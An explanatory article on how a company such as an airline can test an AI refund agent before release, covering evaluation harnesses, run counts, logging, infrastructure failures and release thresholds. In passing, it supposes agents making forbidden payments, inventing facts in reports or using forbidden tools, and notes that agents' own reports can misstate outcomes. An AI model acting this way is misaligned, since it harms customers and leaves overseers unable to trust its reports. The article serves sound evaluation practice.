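Before releasing a new version of its refund agent, an airline can test it with an evaluation harness, which is software that runs tasks, grades the results and stores a record. In Inspect, a widely used open-source harness developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a test combines a dataset of tasks, one or more "solvers" that produce the answers (here, the agent in its scaffold) and a scorer that grades them.

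Each run needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with a fresh copy of the airline's bookings database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists shared state, caches and exhausted resources among the common causes of misleading scores. If two runs share a database, for example, the agent in the second may find that the refund has already been paid. Inspect can manage the sandboxes, repeat each task a set number of times and stop a run that reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or cost.

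Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) includes a harness that works with agents built in any framework and covers nine benchmarks, in fields such as web navigation and customer service. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), the project also includes a public leaderboard and an automated analysis of agents' logs.

The choice of harness can affect the score. METR ran five models on the same tasks in Inspect and in Vivaria, its own older harness. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. METR suspects that these two models were sensitive to differences in scaffolding and prompts. On a larger set of tasks, o3's time horizons in the two harnesses were nearly equal, at 116 and 119 minutes. To be safe, the airline should test the old and new versions of its agent in the same harness.

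### How many runs?

Suppose the airline has 100 refund requests and wants five runs of each, five rewordings and two kinds of fault, such as a payment service that times out and a database that returns errors. With the original wording and the fault-free condition, that makes six wordings and three conditions. Testing every combination takes

$$100 \times 6 \times 3 \times 5 = 9{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

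At 50 cents a run, this would cost $4,500. Smaller designs are cheaper but provide less information.

| Design | Runs | What the airline can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, five runs each | 9,000 | – |
| One change at a time, five runs each | 4,000 | Whether faults do more harm when the request is reworded |
| Five runs of each original, one run of each changed version | 1,200 | Whether a change or chance made a particular request fail |
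| Five runs of each original only | 500 | The effects of rewording and faults |
| One run of each original only | 100 | How consistent the agent is |

The 1,200-run design is a good start because it shows the average effect of each fault and allows the comparison Faghih and colleagues made between five wordings and five repeats of one wording. After a later change, the airline can rerun the requests that failed. It should report those runs separately, because requests chosen for their failures will tend to do better next time by chance.

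If the airline can do only 100 runs, running 100 requests once each gives a more precise average than running 20 requests five times each, as the earlier formula for error bars implies. But the airline can't estimate pass^5 from single runs.

Before paying for the fault tests, the airline should check a few trajectories to confirm that the faults reach the agent, because automatic retries hid most faults from the agent in Rabanser and colleagues' setup. *WAREX* (2025) added network and server faults to existing benchmarks for web agents. On WebArena, network errors lowered the success rate from 12.4% to 3.7%. On WebVoyager, network errors cut the success rate by a factor of 21 but server errors by a factor of only 1.4, because the scaffold sent the agent to Google when a page failed. A fault test therefore measures the scaffold as well as the model.

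### What to record

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) sets out good practice for outside evaluators. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. The guidance advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge model, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It does not cover agent tests, though it notes that its practices apply to many of them. The record of an agent test also has to include the scaffold, tools and budgets.

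| What to fix and record | Why a repeat could otherwise differ |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Another provider may serve a less precise copy |
| Scaffold and code version | The new scaffold may handle errors differently |
| Full prompts | A template may insert the date |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | More reasoning usually raises scores and costs |
| Tool versions and starting data | The same call may return different information |
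| Limits on time, tokens and cost | The agent may run out before it finishes |
| Judge model and its instructions | Reworded instructions can change verdicts |
| Failed calls and retries | An outage may look like the agent's mistake |

Inspect records much of this automatically. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, a log holds the model's name and settings, the versions of software packages, the limits, and any errors and retries. It also identifies the version of the test code and whether someone had changed it without saving a new version. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for errors and the first few calls to each model, so an evaluator who wants all of them has to change a setting. The airline also has to record the versions of outside services, such as its payment system.

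Once the agent is serving customers, the airline needs similar records from its live system. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for details such as the model requested, the model that responded and the number of tokens used, so different analysis tools can read the same records.

### When the infrastructure fails

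*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded about 27% of the Terminal-Bench trials it analysed because of infrastructure errors, such as crashed sandboxes and provider interruptions. If random errors ruined 27% of the runs of an agent that otherwise succeeds 60% of the time, counting those runs as failures would lower its score to 44%. Even an agent that otherwise never fails would have a pass^5 of only 77% if random errors ruined 5% of its runs.

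Leaving out runs that ended in a fault can also bias the score. Suppose half of the airline's requests take five calls each, and the agent handles 90% of those requests correctly. The other half take 50 calls each, and it handles 30% correctly. Its true average is 60%. If each call has a 1% chance of a fault that ends the run, faults end 5% of the short runs and 39% of the long ones. Short runs are then overrepresented among those that remain, which raises the measured average to about 67%.

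| Treatment of ruined runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 52% |
| Leave them out | 67% |
| Rerun them until every request has five complete runs | 60% |

Exhausted quotas can also make models look better than they are. This happened in Khanal and colleagues' early trial, where some models used up their quotas before the long tasks.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) checked its data for this kind of bias. About 6% of samples had failed, over 95% of them because of outside infrastructure. These failures came in bursts during which every new run failed, so the researchers concluded that most of the affected runs had stopped before the model wrote anything. Such losses are unlikely to depend on how well the model was doing.

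A call can fail because of the model as well as the infrastructure. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), models ran companies in a simulated supply chain, and the software treated each failed call as an order for zero units and logged it as a rule violation. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, as did eight of Luna's. Luna had exceeded a limit of 20 requests a minute, and its failures stopped once the software kept to that limit. But seven of DeepSeek's calls in the second round failed because the model used all 12,000 of its allowed tokens on hidden reasoning and wrote no answer. Those calls would also have failed for a customer, so discarding them would overstate the agent's reliability.

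Evaluators should decide in advance which faults require a rerun, and apply the rule whether or not the run succeeded. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) adopted such a rule after a vision service went offline. The agent correctly reported that vision was down, but the run was still scored as a failure. The researchers now treat any run with that connection error as inconclusive, even if it succeeded. Discarding only the failed runs would make the score too high.

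*Accelerate Bench* (2026) gives an unusually full account of its runs. It reports 768 scored runs from eight agents, after excluding 215 that ended in API failures and 108 that ended in infrastructure cancellations. It counted timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures, and chose which runs to include by completion time and status, not by score. *Group of Skills* (2026) also excluded infrastructure failures and counted timeouts. By contrast, *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) kept tasks with errors in the total. Five of its Terminal-Bench tasks timed out during testing for both agents it compared. This lowered both scores equally, but the scores aren't directly comparable with those from a study that excludes such tasks.

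Timeouts fall between agent failures and infrastructure errors, because an agent may run out of time while it waits for a busy provider. Inspect therefore lets evaluators limit working time, which excludes most waiting, as well as clock time. Evaluators who inject faults also need to label them, or a filter for infrastructure errors may remove the runs they wanted to study.

### Reading the trajectories

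A score doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or the test was broken, so evaluators have to examine the trajectories. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard procedure for doing this, with example code for the Inspect Scout library. Reading 1,200 trajectories by hand would be slow. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit Transluce, uses language models to search and summarise large collections of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check such tools against human labels on a representative sample, as they would any judge model.

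Outsiders can repeat this analysis only if they can see the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that developers release logs by default, with restricted access where necessary. It also calls for a public list of each benchmark's known problems, since reports of these problems are now scattered across papers, blogs and social media.

### Deciding whether to release

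The airline should set its minimum scores before seeing the results. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way for banks to do this. A profile describes how independently the agent works, where it operates, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. It also sets "floors", pass/fail conditions the agent must meet however high its average score is. For example, an agent that reviews possible financial crimes fails if it invents a fact in a report. The profile expires after a fixed period or after a major change to the model, tools or controls.

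A floor becomes stricter as the number of runs increases. An agent that makes a forbidden payment in 0.1% of runs has a 61% chance of completing 500 runs without making one, but almost no chance of completing 9,000. A company could therefore pass more easily by testing less, unless the floor specifies the number of runs. Hsu and colleagues list the right number of repeats as an open question. Their worked examples require agents to recognise requests outside their domain at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but give no figure.

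Human approval needs testing too. If staff have to approve every refund, Hsu and colleagues would check how long they take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the profile classes the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested this approach, a working draft from September 2026, on real deployments.

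If the airline releases the agent, it can rerun a regression set after each update and watch for changes in customers' requests. Libraries such as Evidently (open source) and alibi-detect (public code under a more restrictive licence) calculate drift statistics for such changes, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

### Guidance and standards

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objected that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and add tests with rewordings and injected faults. A broader NIST draft,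 TEVV-Athlon, was open for comment from August to October 2026. Pan and colleagues summarise its four stages as stating objectives, building evaluations for the context, applying measurements and questioning the evidence.

NIST has tested its statistical guidance on real results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. To estimate the latter, it recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the probability $p_i$ of a correct answer to question $i$ follows

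$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \theta-d_i$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty, usually assumed to follow a bell curve. NIST applied this approach to 22 models on three benchmarks and got narrower error bars than with simple averages. The gain depends on the extra assumptions being right.

The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, the models answered the same question more consistently, but their success varied more from question to question.

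*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a standard connection between agents and test software. Its three commands start an agent, advance it by one turn and reset it between tests. After each turn, the agent returns its visible answer, its tool calls and an explanation that is safe to share with an evaluator. A run fails if any required check fails, so an agent that reaches the right answer with a forbidden tool doesn't pass.

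The protocol has working code, including adapters for four popular agent frameworks. But it relies on what the agent or its adapter reports, so an evaluator still has to check the database to confirm, for example, that a refund went through. Its tool for tracking results over time compares average pass rates and doesn't estimate pass^k. Wattamwar and colleagues say they have no evidence yet that the protocol catches more defects than checking outcomes alone, or that independently written versions work together.
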